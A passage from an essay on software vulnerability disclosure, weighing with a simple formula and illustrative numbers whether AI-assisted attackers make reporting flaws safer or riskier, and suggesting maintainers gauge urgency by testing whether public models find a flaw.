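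Reporting a flaw reduces harm when *p* > *q* × *u*, so it matters whether AI first raises attackers' chance of finding a flaw on their own (*p*) or their chance of working it out from the fix (*q*). Suppose half of all installations lack a fix when attacks begin, so *u* is 50%. If *p* and *q* are both 10%, reporting is better because 10% is more than 5%. If AI raises *p* to 20% and *q* to 90%, silence is better because 20% is less than 45%. Once *p* reaches 90% and *q* reaches 100%, reporting is better again because 90% is more than 50%.

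These numbers are invented, but the growth in attacks on published flaws suggests that some self-hosted software may now be at the middle stage. Even there, not reporting a flaw helps only until attackers get better models, so it makes more sense to report it privately and use the disclosure window to prepare fixes for every supported version.

Evaluators can also estimate how urgent a flaw is by giving the same software to public models. If one of them finds the flaw, attackers could find it today, and the maintainer should handle that report first. If none of them finds it after several attempts, the maintainer probably has more time.
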